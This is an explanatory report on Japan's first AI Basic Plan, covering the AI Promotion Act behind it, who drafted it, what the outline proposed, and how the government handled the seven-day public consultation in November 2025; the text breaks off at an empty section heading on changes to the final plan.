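# Japan's draft AI Basic Plan and its 2025 public consultation

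## The law behind the plan and the steps to its adoption

The Japanese Cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan, a national strategy for artificial intelligence, on 23 December 2025. The AI Promotion Act, passed earlier that year, requires the government to have such a plan. The plan covers four areas: using AI more widely, strengthening Japan's ability to develop it, governing it, and adapting industry, work and education to it. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the ministries for the prime minister, ran the drafting. This took a little over three months, during which the government invited public comments once, from 21 to 27 November.

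Officials began their case for a strategy with the view that Japan had fallen behind in AI. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ基本計画骨子（たたき台）* (2025), a set of slides for ministers, put private investment in AI in Japan at about $0.9 billion in 2024, 14th in the world, against about $109 billion in the United States. About 27% of people in Japan had used a generative AI service, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. The officials concluded that failing to use AI at all was the greatest risk.

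### What the AI Promotion Act requires

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act (No. 53 of 2025) on 28 May 2025. Parts of it took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September. Japanese officials usually call it the "AI Act", so it can be confused with the European Union's law of that name. Japan's is a framework law that sets principles, creates a body to steer policy and lists what the government has to do, whereas the EU's bans some uses of AI and regulates others under threat of fines. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) gives two reasons for passing the Act: Japan was slow to develop and use AI, and many of its people were uneasy about the technology. Existing criminal law and industry-specific laws still apply.

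Four of its articles matter for the plan.

Article 3 sets out the Act's basic principles. Japan should keep its own capacity for AI research and make its AI industry more competitive, because the technology matters to the economy and national security. Policy should cover everything from basic research to everyday use. AI research and use should be transparent so that they stay within proper bounds, and Japan should take a leading part in international cooperation. The Act does not rank promotion and caution against each other.

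Article 13 requires the government to prepare a guideline on the appropriate research, development and use of AI, in line with international norms. Officials wrote it alongside the plan, and many of the same meetings covered both, so the two are easy to confuse. The guideline is meant for companies, research bodies and the public, and relies on their voluntary efforts.

Article 16 comes closest to giving the government a supervisory power. The government gathers information on AI, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests, and works out countermeasures. It can then give businesses guidance, advice and information. In December 2025 it was still unclear how far this power could support the guideline. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第３回）議事概要* (2025) records that the legal scholar Naoto Ikegai wanted the government to clarify how the guideline relates to Article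 16, tie the guideline to public procurement, and monitor whether anyone follows it.

Article 18 requires the plan, and its second paragraph lists the contents: the basic policy for promoting AI, the measures that the government should take, and whatever else the government needs to carry them out. Chapters 2 to 4 of the plan's outline take their headings from these three items. The Cabinet Office's drafting notes from January 2025, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） ご指摘事項とその対応について* (2025), record that the measures should include work on the surrounding conditions as well as direct promotion of AI. This helps explain why a plan to promote AI also covers copyright, schooling and employment.

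### What legal force the plan has

The plan directs ministries and puts no duties on companies. Article 18 calls for measures that the government should take. In the Cabinet Office's outline, *人工知能基本計画骨子（案）*, nearly every measure ends with the names of the responsible ministries, and where several share the work, a double circle usually marks the lead. The Digital Agency leads on AI inside central government, and the communications ministry leads on AI in local government. Ministries that don't act on their items have to answer to the prime minister rather than a court.

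However, the Cabinet Office's summary of the Act also says that businesses must cooperate with state measures. The Cabinet Office's article-by-article explanation of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), lists this provision as Article 7. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC remarked in September 2025 that the Act was making cooperation with the government an obligation. The obligation comes from the Act, but the plan lists state measures and so partly determines what businesses must cooperate with. Enforcement is limited. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reported that the Act as it stands goes no further than investigation, guidance and advice.

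A basic plan cannot impose binding duties by itself. That would need a change in the law, which the government is now preparing. In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group proposed requiring providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures and report to the state. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), the 18 November version of the proposal also covers foreign providers and would penalise only those who fail to report or who disobey an order.

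### Who drew up the plan

The AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of all Cabinet ministers under the prime minister, is formally responsible for the plan. The Japan Times reported that the government set it up on 1 September 2025, the day the Act came fully into force, to formulate the plan and establish the guideline. The Headquarters sets the political direction of the work and commits each minister to a share of it, but no drafting is done there. Its first meeting lasted 20 minutes and its third lasted ten, and ministers spent much of that time on prepared statements about their own ministries.

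The minister for AI strategy chairs a subordinate council of senior officials. Under the Cabinet Office's *「人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について」の一部改正について（案）*, the council's job is to get the ministries to work together on AI.

Outside advice comes from the Expert Panel, which had 16 members in autumn 2025: academics, two lawyers in private practice, executives from companies such as Sony, NEC and the AI developer Sakana AI, and the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government-affiliated body that evaluates AI models. The members elected Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, as chair. A fair number of the members had also advised on the law. Matsuo had already chaired the AI Strategy Council, an earlier advisory body, and the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) shows four other future panel members at the council's meeting of 2 June, days after the Act passed.

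The secretariat, an office for science, technology and innovation policy within the Cabinet Office, drafted the plan. Its officials brought each draft to the panel, listened to the members and the ministries, and revised it. The same five officials attended all three panel meetings that autumn, even though the ministers above them changed.

### From rough outline to Cabinet decision

The plan went through four stages. The rough outline (たたき台) was a first sketch for discussion. The outline (骨子) was longer and named the responsible ministries, but it was still written in notes rather than full sentences. The full draft (案) was the first version in continuous prose. The Headquarters and then the Cabinet approved the final plan.

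| Date in 2025 | Step | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | First Headquarters meeting, under Prime Minister Ishiba | Rough outline |
| 19 September | First Expert Panel meeting | Rough outline |
| 4 November | Second Expert Panel meeting | Outline, still in draft |
| November, after the 4th (exact day uncertain) | Second Headquarters meeting | Outline |
| 21–27 November | Public comment | Outline |
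| 5 December | Third Expert Panel meeting | Full draft |
| 19 December | Third Headquarters meeting, under Prime Minister Takaichi | Final plan |
| 23 December | Cabinet decision | Final plan |

The plan's basic design was in place before the panel first met. On 12 September Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told ministers to start drafting around four policies, which the Cabinet Office's minutes, *人工知能戦略本部（第１回） 議事概要* (2025), list as using AI, creating AI, making AI more trustworthy and working together with AI. The rough outline presented that day already had a section for each. When the panel met a week later, Minoru Kiuchi, then minister for AI strategy, explained that ministers had seen the outline and that the government wanted to finish the plan by the end of the year. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要* (2025) records a wide-ranging discussion after that, in which members commented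 on the existing structure.

In October, Sanae Takaichi succeeded Ishiba as prime minister, and Kimi Onoda took over the AI portfolio from Kiuchi, who stayed in the Cabinet as minister for growth strategy. The new government kept the four policies and the year-end deadline, and its changes at this stage were mostly in emphasis. Onoda told the panel on 4 November that trustworthy AI, whose reliability is supposed to be Japan's competitive strength, was an example of the "crisis-management investment" that Takaichi was promoting. That phrase then appeared in the outline submitted to the Headquarters.

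The November panel meeting was the members' main chance to shape the outline before the public saw it. Matsuo concluded that they broadly agreed with its direction. They also approved six working groups to prepare for the work that would follow the plan's adoption. Some of their remarks influenced the text. Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo support centre for the Global Partnership on AI, asked for the risks to include dependence on AI, and the version that went to the Headquarters lists "excessive dependence". Tetsuro Fukunaga, a senior official in the secretariat, said that this was only an outline and that the specific measures would go into the full text at the end of the year. So, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回）議事概要* (2025), officials already intended the full text to contain more than the outline about to go out for comment.

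The public could comment on the outline of the plan but never on the full draft. The consultation ran from 21 to 27 November and also covered the outline of the guideline. Both outlines were in note form, which was an obstacle for some respondents. The business federation 新経済連盟 asked for complete sentences in its *「人工知能基本計画骨子・人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針骨子」に対する意見書* (2025), because the clipped phrases could be read in more than one way. Its example was the statement that AI contributes to peace-building, which could mean either that AI does so or that it might.

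The full draft followed on 5 December, eight days after comments closed. The secretariat told the panel that the draft took the comments into account. Eight days is a short time to read several hundred submissions and write a national strategy, so much of the text was presumably already being written before the last comments arrived. Onoda thanked the public and said the government would finish both documents in light of the comments.

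The full text of the guideline went out for a second round of comments from 5 to 11 December, but the full draft of the plan did not get its own round. According to the minutes, Fukunaga said the guideline was put out for comment again because it broadly concerned businesses and the public. The distinction makes some sense in law, since the plan instructs ministries while the guideline describes how everyone else should behave. It is less convincing in substance, because the plan sets out where the government will put its money and effort and which laws it will reconsider.

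The panel also had little opportunity to go through the full draft. Eleven of the 16 members attended on 5 December. Yohei Sadoshima, president of the creators' agency Cork, who had spoken about AI and copyright at both earlier meetings, was absent. The members gave their opinions in a single session and then left the final handling of both texts to Matsuo as chair. Any differences between the full draft and the final plan therefore date from the following two weeks, when Matsuo and the secretariat were responsible for the text.

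The Headquarters approved the plan without amendment on 19 December, and Takaichi gave seven instructions for carrying it out. She told Onoda and the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, to build up AISI towards a staff of 200, about the size of its British counterpart. According to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略本部（第３回）議事概要* (2025), she also asked Onoda for a fuller version of the plan by the summer of 2026, with investment targets and a roadmap. OECD's *AI Basic Plan* (2026) confirms that the Cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December. This step was a formality because the Headquarters is made up of the Cabinet's members.

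The outline had promised yearly revisions for the time being, and the Headquarters approved a draft of the second, fuller plan as scheduled, on 10 July 2026, according to 首相官邸's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), the prime minister's office's account of the meeting. This time the public saw a prose draft before the decision, though again for less than a week. In 新経済連盟's *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), the same business federation complained about the haste but accepted that the government did not have to ask for comments at all.

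## What the outline proposed

The Cabinet Office's outline is 12 pages of short notes in four chapters. The chapters cover the reasons for a strategy, the principles and policies behind it, the measures, and how ministers will follow up on them. The third chapter lists 59 measures, but a review of regulations that hold back AI appears twice.

### The diagnosis and the goal

The outline begins with the argument that AI has become indispensable and other countries are competing to develop it, while Japan uses it too little and invests little in it relative to the size of its economy. The slides that ministers saw in September gave figures for this, but the outline does not.

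Officials presented AI as a remedy for three old problems: a shrinking population, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. The Cabinet Office's AI policy office, AI政策推進室 (2026), later quantified these problems in slides. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population fell by about a fifth, or roughly 15 million people, in 30 years. Companies' capital investment stayed at 80 to 90 trillion yen over the same period. Real wages per person rose by about 3%, compared with about 50% in the United States.

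The outline nevertheless describes the moment as a chance for a "counter-offensive" (反転攻勢). Its reasoning is that competition in AI is changing and that Japan has high-quality data from industry, medicine and research that could give it an advantage, but it doesn't explain what is changing. The final plan, translated into English as the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), adds that the market increasingly values applications built for particular industries. That makes the argument easier to follow, since a country that can't match American spending on general-purpose models might still do well with data from its own factories and hospitals.

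Two members of the Expert Panel disliked the word "counter-offensive". Arisa Ema, who studies AI governance at the University of Tokyo, thought foreigners might misread it, and Yuko Harayama thought it made Japan look like a country trying to catch up. Officials kept the word but added that Japan would pursue the counter-offensive "together with the world".

The outline's goal is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The Japan Times had already reported a similar aim in the September draft. The outline contains no ranking or test for this goal, so it would be hard to tell when Japan had met it.

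The outline also acknowledges that many people are anxious about AI. It lists risks including errors, discrimination, crime, excessive dependence, job losses and cyberattacks. The government is to track these risks and ensure that AI is transparent, fair and safe, which should reassure the public. Officials blamed low use of AI partly on poor understanding of its effects and risks, so reassuring people also supports the push for wider use.

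### The principles and the loop from use to development

The outline has three principles. The main one is to promote innovation and deal with risks at the same time, and the other two are ways of doing this. One is for the government to work in a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting, so that it can respond quickly to change. The other is to combine domestic and foreign policy, so that Japan becomes a hub connecting AI work in different countries.

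The economic argument depends on a loop between using AI and developing it. People, companies and public bodies first use the most advanced AI available anywhere, which reveals problems and produces data. Developers in Japan then use data shared between organisations to build technology that solves those problems, and the better technology attracts more users. Officials expected this to work because research and practical use are unusually close together in AI.

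The weak point in the outline's reasoning is the claim that using more AI will lead to more AI development in Japan. A hospital in Osaka that adopts an American model may well give revenue and experience to the American developer. The outline partly addresses this with measures such as shared data platforms and public demand for AI robots. Kunihiro Tanaka, president of the cloud company Sakura Internet, had told the panel that more AI in the public sector would create openings for domestic AI firms, but the outline's measures on government use do not favor Japanese suppliers.

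### Using AI

The first policy has 15 measures. It starts with the government itself, followed by municipalities because they have to maintain services with fewer resources. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the panel's November meeting, the Digital Agency planned to extend Gennai, its generative AI platform for officials, to other ministries and to develop tools that help draft answers for the Diet and examine permit applications. The agency logs how officials of different ranks use the platform, so the government could already measure this part of the policy.

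Another measure promotes AI in many fields, including medicine, care for the elderly, finance, schools, farming and public transport. The Cabinet Office's AI office coordinates this measure. The defence ministry and the National Police Agency each have a measure on using AI in their own work.

The AI office would also lead on data, making government data machine-readable and building a platform to link data from fields such as medicine, education, agriculture and construction. The proposal for machine-readable data was added after the panel discussed a draft on 4 November. At that meeting, Masaya Mori of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY called for documents that AI can read. The outline doesn't specify which data organisations should share, as the Japan Association of New Economy pointed out in its comments.

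### Personal data for AI development

The last measure under this policy is a change to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. The law generally requires a company to get a person's consent before passing their data to another organisation or collecting sensitive information such as medical history. Getting consent from everyone in a large dataset is often impractical, so the outline proposes reconsidering the consent rules for AI development that can count as producing statistics, along with ways of making companies comply.

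This project began before the plan, when the Personal Information Protection Commission, the regulator responsible for the law, started its review in November 2023. In June 2025 the Cabinet called for an early bill. The regulator's policy paper, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026), proposes that organisations could share personal data, and collect sensitive information that is already public, without consent if they used it only for statistics or similar work. In return, the regulator could fine companies for serious abuses. The fine would equal what the company gained and apply only if the case involved more than 1,000 people and the company had failed to take reasonable care.

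The Diet passed the amendment on 10 July 2026. PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) notes that the law also covers foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan when selling goods or services to them. The main provisions must take effect by 16 July 2028.

The exemption covers only some AI development. The lawyer Masayuki Watanabe, in *個人情報保護法ニュース No.22* (2026), explains that the test is whether the output relates back to an individual. Training a general model on patterns in a large body of data can qualify, but a system that scores individual job applicants generally doesn't. An organisation that supplies data under the exemption must sign a written agreement with the recipient. Both parties' names and the purpose must be public, and the recipient can't use the exemption to pass the data on.

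Medical records caused the most argument in the Diet. The exemption for collecting sensitive information covers only what is already public, but the exemption for supplying data to others has no such limit. The government confirmed that the second exemption could cover unpublished medical histories with names attached, though supplying names that are clearly unnecessary and easy to remove would be illegal. Opposition parties tried to exclude sensitive information but lost the vote in an upper house committee. Readers of the outline in November 2025 could hardly have anticipated this dispute, because the outline described the measure in only a few lines. The regulator had published its thinking that March, but they would have had to know where to look.

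### Developing AI in Japan

The second policy has 16 measures meant to enable Japan to research and build AI itself. The reasons are partly national security and partly economic, since Japan pays foreign providers of digital services more than it earns from selling such services abroad.

The AI office leads the work on trustworthy AI that reflects Japanese culture and customs, including better Japanese-language data. This work includes foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt into more specific products. The outline leaves open whether Japan should train such models from scratch or build on existing ones, a choice that considerably affects the cost. Ren Ito, co-founder of Sakana AI, told the panel that developers could now make new models out of existing ones, which gives smaller developers a chance. He also said that further training was essential for adding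 Japanese values. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony warned that models with good Japanese wouldn't be enough for Japanese companies that operate worldwide.

Officials had high hopes for "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines in the real world. The AI office, the education ministry and the industry ministry are to promote its development and testing, including for self-driving vehicles. They are to do this partly through government demand for AI robots, one of the few cases in which the outline has the state create a market. The education ministry also leads work on AI for scientific research and on the successor to the Fugaku supercomputer.

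All of this requires computing power and electricity. The communications ministry leads on data centres, faster optical networks and the joint planning of power and communications infrastructure. The industry ministry leads on supply chains. It told the panel it was promoting the installation of more graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and technology that lets distant data centres work like one computer. The outline envisages joint public and private investment, supported by tax measures and the economic security law, but gives no amount. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the panel, had asked for an amount and a period, which he thought would make the plan more credible.

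### Governing AI

The third policy has 11 measures and relies mainly on voluntary action. The AI office is to prepare the guideline under the AI Promotion Act, encourage companies to follow it, and investigate how AI affects people's lives. Public bodies have a separate duty to account for decisions made with AI, so that the grounds for them stay clear.

The outline assigns the technical work to AISI and calls for a "drastic strengthening" of the institute, led by the AI office, so that it can evaluate models for more than safety. The government would use these evaluations to understand the risks and decide how to respond. The outline doesn't specify what happens when a model does badly, and no measure gives AISI the power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

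The outline's international proposals centre on the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 countries launched it in 2023 under Japan's presidency and agreed on voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Countries outside the G7 can support it through a Friends Group, which grew to 58 countries and regions after Indonesia joined in September 2025 and Egypt in October. The communications ministry leads on expanding these ties, especially with Southeast Asia and other developing regions. The foreign ministry told the panel that it next wanted more companies to sign up. A large membership gives Japan influence over international norms but is weak evidence that developers follow the code.

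The foreign ministry also leads, with the defence ministry, on international talks about military uses of AI, including the REAIM conferences on responsible military AI and the discussions on lethal autonomous weapons. Japan's position is that these talks should balance humanitarian concerns against security. The outline promotes military AI at home but proposes no domestic rules for it.

### Adapting work, law and education

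The fourth policy is the longest, with 17 measures. The AI office, working with the labour ministry and others, is to study which jobs AI replaces and which it supports, and then design measures in response. The main one is retraining, both for employees in general and for "advanced essential workers", meaning people in essential services who use technology to become more productive. The government is to repeat the analysis as AI improves. The outline doesn't mention income support for people who lose their jobs.

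The industry ministry leads a study of civil liability, or who should pay when AI causes harm. The wording commits the government only to considering the question.

One measure concerns content holders, the owners of rights in works such as news, music and images. The Cabinet Office's intellectual property office is to draw up guidelines on paying them and make the use of their works more transparent. The draft of 4 November mentioned only transparency and the protection of property. At that day's meeting, Yohei Sadoshima warned that Japanese publishers and studios were doing little more than raising the problem of copyright infringement, and that the state had to act. The version submitted to the Headquarters added payment. It also added farming to a list of promising industries, after Harayama had pointed out its absence.

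The vaguest measures concern human capabilities, the plan's term for abilities such as creativity, judgment and communication. The AI office is to keep exploring how people and AI should divide roles, while the education and labour ministries work on schooling and ways of working. Harayama had asked for concrete measures with the education ministry at the centre, but the outline gives that ministry the lead only on education.

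### Follow-up and what remained open

Under the outline, the AI Strategic Headquarters would monitor progress and consult the panel. The headquarters is made up of the ministers whose departments would carry out the measures, so the government would largely be checking its own work. The AI office, part of the secretariat that drafted the outline, would lead on 28 of the 59 measures. The plan is also meant to fit with the government's other plans for science and digital policy.

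The outline's reason for the yearly revisions is that AI changes quickly. According to the Cabinet Office's June 2026 notice, officials began work on the next plan immediately after the Cabinet adopted the first.

None of the 59 measures has a deadline, a numerical target, a budget or a penalty. The outline calls them examples and says more will follow. Many commit the responsible ministry only to promoting, supporting or considering something.

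The outline lacked targets partly because of disagreement over them. Mori wanted a target for AI use in every generation and suggested making 90% of official documents readable by AI within two years. Naoto Ikegai wanted targets for safety as well, with AISI's budget and staff measured against those of its foreign counterparts. Ema feared that simple usage targets would lead people to adopt AI for show, and preferred to count useful examples. The lawyer Atsushi Okada thought targets could soon become outdated, but that the government should set out timelines and responsibilities as clearly as possible whether or not it set targets. The outline did this only for responsibilities.

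Tetsuro Fukunaga of the secretariat told the panel that officials would look for balanced targets and study those of other countries. Jiji Press's *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* (2025) reported targets for public use and private investment on 6 December, nine days after the consultation closed. Commenters could therefore argue about the policy's direction but had no figures to judge its scale by.

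## What the public said and how the government replied

The outline drew 603 comments in seven days, 171 from organisations and 432 from individuals. The Cabinet Office published 25 of them, with a reply to each, in its *「人工知能基本計画骨子」に関する意見募集の結果概要* (2025).

| Part of the outline | Organisations | Individuals | Total | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General comments | 28 | 66 | 94 | 5 |
| Chapter 1, reasons for a strategy | 22 | 127 | 149 | 6 |
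| Chapter 2, principles and policies | 6 | 39 | 45 | 2 |
| Chapter 3, measures | 113 | 183 | 296 | 10 |
| Chapter 4, follow-up | 2 | 17 | 19 | 2 |
| Total | 171 | 432 | 603 | 25 |

Organisations wrote mainly about the measures. Individuals often did too, but almost three in ten of their comments concerned chapter 1.

The Cabinet Office did not publish how many people and organisations took part, but there were fewer than 603 because the figures count separate points. For example, it listed two passages from one letter by the newspaper publishers' association under different parts of the outline.

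The published comments don't show how common each view was. The Cabinet Office chose the 25 published comments, which it calls representative, and noted that it had edited some comments. It didn't explain its choice or say how many other people made the same points. Those who discussed the results at a panel meeting on 5 December also stressed different things. According to the minutes, Onoda said the comments were mainly about combining innovation with risk management, a description broad enough to cover nearly all of the 25. Akiko Murakami, the head of AISI, saw strong public concern about rights and safety. The Cabinet Office's intellectual property office acknowledged that many comments were about intellectual property.

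In 13 of the 25 replies, the government only noted the comment "for reference" in future policymaking. It thanked six commenters for their support and promised six others a change to the text.

### Copyright, deepfakes and other points noted for reference

Nine of the 25 comments touched on the rights of people whose work goes into AI. Japanese copyright law has an exception that often lets developers train models on published works without permission, and many creators and publishers want developers to be required to ask and pay. One commenter urged the government not to let the easiest country for AI become the country that cares least about copyright. Another argued that people would stop sharing their work if AI used it against their will and got the credit, which would eventually leave developers with worse training data. This commenter would still allow wide use of data for urgent purposes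 such as medicine and accident prevention, as long as it hardly affected creators. The argument about training data is stronger than a plain demand for consent because it gives a government that wants more AI development its own reason to protect creators. The government noted both comments for reference, including in its work on the guideline.

People who wanted binding rules against deepfakes got the same answer. One listed fake news reports, fraud and arrests abroad over child pornography, and disputed the government's claim that existing law could deal with such cases. Another worried about the outline's advice to try using AI first, saying that no law deterred people from misusing it. This commenter suggested a licence system so that people who understood AI would use it before everyone else. A third wanted penalties for harm, labels on AI output, and models trained only on data whose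 owners had consented.

These commenters asked for rules with legal force, which the guideline doesn't have. The panel came closer to answering them in its discussion. Murakami thought the government should start by strengthening its voluntary guidelines while also considering changes to the law. Atsushi Okada wanted officials to work out which deepfakes existing law covers and where it falls short, and then tell the public.

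The government also mentioned the guideline in its reply to a comment on defence. The commenter found the scope and safety standards for military AI unclear and asked for concrete rules in line with international standards, including a final decision by humans and safeguards against systems running out of control. The government took no position on either measure in its reply.

The government answered some requests by pointing to passages that had little to do with them. One commenter wanted the plan to guarantee seats on the government's advisory bodies for content holders, performers, creators and experts who are sceptical of generative AI in the arts. The government replied that the plan would call for active cooperation between industry, academia and government. The Expert Panel already included Yohei Sadoshima, who runs a creators' agency, but the commenter wanted much broader representation.

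Another commenter asked the government to consider the welfare and rights of AI as part of a society in which people and AI work together. The government noted the comment for reference and added that the plan aimed to leave nobody behind in the AI society. That aim is about people, so the government did not address whether AI systems could have interests of their own.

### The edits the government promised

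Most of the edits the government promised were to make the text clearer or fuller, as commenters had asked. One commenter complained that the term "human capabilities" was too vague to accept or criticise and sounded like wartime propaganda about willpower. The government promised to explain the term more carefully.

The commenter on municipalities said that in ageing regions where few people know much about AI, local officials may not know where to start and may adopt AI without first deciding what problem it should solve. The commenter wanted the government to train officials first, who could then teach residents. The government promised a footnote with examples of good practice by municipalities. These could give officials ideas, but they are not the training the commenter asked for. The government also promised a footnote in reply to another commenter, who had asked for regional centres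 to support AI research.

One commenter agreed with developing AI in Japan but warned against insisting on home-grown technology. The commenter said Japan could end up with models that suit only its own market and diverge from international standards, which the Japanese call "Galapagos" after the islands' isolated species. The commenter wanted the plan to commit Japan to working with foreign research bodies on open, compatible data and standards. The government promised to add phrases such as "overseas expansion" and "cooperation with other countries" in several places.

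Another commenter asked for much more investment and more support for companies, and objected to the idea that Japan was merely catching up. The government promised to add the word "leadership" to a passage on international networks, but didn't respond to the request for more investment.

The sixth promised edit concerned public procurement. The newspaper publishers' association wanted the government to get permission from rights holders and pay them if it built datasets itself, and to check whether developers had dealt properly with rights before buying their AI. The government noted the main demand for reference but promised a fuller passage on proper procurement. Of the nine comments about rights, only this one led to a promised edit. None of the six promised edits, as worded, would add a new measure to the plan.

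### Support for the plan

The six commenters whom the government thanked liked the plan's general direction. One praised the plan for combining innovation with risk management and wanted rules to depend on the level of risk, without heavy regulation. Another supported the goal of making Japan the easiest country for AI, but asked for short-term milestones alongside longer-term goals and a clear account of who would do what. Two supported a stronger AISI. One thought it should develop standard safety practices with industry and civil society, and the other wanted it to lead international discussions and promote Japan's model of cooperation between government and business.

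Most of these comments included requests as well as praise, but the government replied only to the praise. One commenter, for instance, agreed that people should strengthen their human capabilities and also asked for help for those most likely to fall behind. The government thanked the commenter for agreeing and said it would use the comment for reference.

### What two full submissions add

Two organisations published their letters, which show what the Cabinet Office left out. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association made four points about the outline in its letter of 27 November 2025, and two of them are among the 25. One is the point about procurement, and the other is a general complaint that AI companies use news without permission and that users who read an AI answer no longer visit the newspaper's website. The association argued that this would leave publishers with less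 money for reporting and harm the public's right to know, and it called for new legislation.

The two missing points addressed the outline's wording more closely. The association considered chapter 2 unbalanced because it concentrated on using and developing AI, and wanted the basic principles to include protecting intellectual property. It also welcomed the measure on paying content holders but doubted that it would work without effective transparency. Publishers can't tell how AI companies use their articles, and few have contracts or receive payment. Some companies also ignore technical blocks, which suggests that giving publishers a way to refuse wouldn't be enough by itself.

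The Cabinet Office did publish the association's harshest remark, which questioned whether the government intended to respect public opinion at all, so the selection wasn't simply a way of hiding criticism. But it left out some of the detail officials would need to turn a complaint into a policy measure.

The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟) raised 17 points about the outline. Only one of the 25 published comments, a request for the government to support companies that publish transparency reports, closely resembles any of them. The published comments do not include the association's most specific demand, a review of the laws that reserve certain work for licensed professionals. The association gave the example of a service that uses generative AI to answer questions by summarising articles on employment issues. In August 2025 the justice ministry had said that such a service might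 break the ban on legal work by non-lawyers. The association argued that rules like this discourage Japanese companies from developing AI services. In the outline, the government promised to review regulations that hold back AI, but it did not name any.

The federation also wanted larger tax credits for AI research and a stronger sense of crisis, arguing that Japan had already lost in cloud computing and would probably lose in AI too. It thought full-scale competition in basic AI technology was unrealistic. Instead, it said, Japan should adapt existing AI and combine it with industries where it is already strong, such as robotics, materials and medical devices, to make products that sell worldwide. This challenged the outline more fundamentally than the published warning about home-grown AI, because it questioned whether Japan should attempt full-scale competition at all.

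### The dispute over the seven days

Three of the 25 comments complained that the seven-day consultation was too short. One asked for about a month, which the commenter regarded as normal, and the newspaper association called the short period extremely regrettable. The period included a weekend and a public holiday on the Monday, so organisations had only four working days to read the outline, agree on a position and send it in. The government told all three that it had set the period to fit its aim of finishing the plan by the end of the year.

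The usual consultation period is 30 days, but the Administrative Procedure Act requires it only for certain kinds of text. The communications ministry, which oversees the procedure, lists them in its survey of consultations in fiscal 2009: orders and rules made under a law, standards for deciding applications or imposing sanctions, and guidelines for administrative guidance (officials' requests and advice to companies and others). A basic plan isn't on the list, and the ministry's flowchart shows consultation on anything else as voluntary.

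Even a Cabinet decision can fall under the 30-day rule if it contains standards of this kind, as the ministry explains in *行政手続法第６章に定める意見公募手続等の運用について* (2006), its instructions to other ministries. But the AI Basic Plan lists work for the ministries themselves, so the rule almost certainly didn't apply. The Japan Association of New Economy accepted this in its letter, even though it too asked for a month.

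The legal standard didn't apply to this consultation, which would have struggled to meet it. Under the 2006 instructions, a ministry needs a compelling reason for a shorter period, such as a fixed date on which new rules have to take effect. Internal convenience, such as the date of an advisory council's meeting, doesn't count. The year-end deadline was the government's own target. The draft also has to be concrete and complete, so a few examples of what the government intends are not enough. The outline described its measures as examples. The critics were asking for little more than the government normally has to provide for a ministerial order.

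### How other consultations compare

The government had allowed much more time a year earlier, when it consulted on the interim report that led to the AI Promotion Act. The Cabinet Office's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) reports 4,557 comments in that consultation. In June 2026 the draft of the revised plan drew almost twice as many in five days, according to *「人工知能基本計画（素案）」に対する意見募集結果概要* (2026). The Cabinet Office also published figures for the two consultations on the guideline, one on its outline and one on its full draft.

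| Text | Period | Organisations | Individuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report before the Act | 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 | 340 | 4,217 | 4,557 |
| Outline of the plan | 21–27 November 2025 | 171 | 432 | 603 |
| Outline of the guideline | 21–27 November 2025 | 54 | 298 | 352 |
| Full draft of the guideline | 5–11 December 2025 | 69 | 308 | 377 |
| Draft of the revised plan | 19–23 June 2026 | 153 | 8,621 | 8,774 |

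The shortest consultation drew the most comments, so the low figure for November can't be due to the length of the period alone. The revised plan may have attracted more people because it covered the consent exemption for personal data, which was still before the Diet. Several published comments object to the exemption. The June notice probably also raised the total, because it limited each comment to 400 characters and required a separate form for each point. The ministry instructed officials in 2006 not to set extremely low character limits, but those instructions apply only to consultations under the Administrative Procedure Act.

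Short consultations may be harder for organisations than for individuals, because organisations often need internal approval before they can comment. The number of comments from organisations fell from 340 to 171 and then 153 as the consultations on the Act and the plan got shorter. But the three consultations covered different texts, and organisations supplied a larger share of the comments in November 2025 (28%) than in the four-week consultation (7%).

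The earlier consultation is also much better documented. The Cabinet Office named the 38 organisations that took part, attributed comments to companies such as Google and Microsoft, and reported that 1,868 individuals took part. It also counted the comments on each section of the report. Almost a quarter of individuals' comments were about the section on whether to rely on law or voluntary rules. Officials reported that individuals wrote mostly about copyright, deepfakes, false information and regulation, while organisations wrote mostly about investigations and certification. This is the best available clue to what the unpublished comments of November 2025 contained, though the commenters in the two consultations may have differed.

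Some of the public comments in that consultation led to more substantial changes. When individuals demanded laws with penalties, officials added a passage to the interim report saying the government would consider a guideline on reducing harmful output, disclosing risks and making training data suitably transparent. In November 2025, the government referred people with similar demands to the guideline it was writing.

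In June 2026 the Cabinet Office published only 24 of the 8,774 comments. One commenter objected that the Japanese term officials had chosen for "agentic AI" suggested that AI would act entirely on its own, and the government agreed to change it. The Japan Association of New Economy again asked for a comment period of about a month. The government replied that the consultation was voluntary and the schedule tight, but that it hoped to create more opportunities to hear from industry, including individual meetings. The 24 published replies include no similar offer to private individuals, who sent 98% of the comments.

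## What changed between the outline and the final plan

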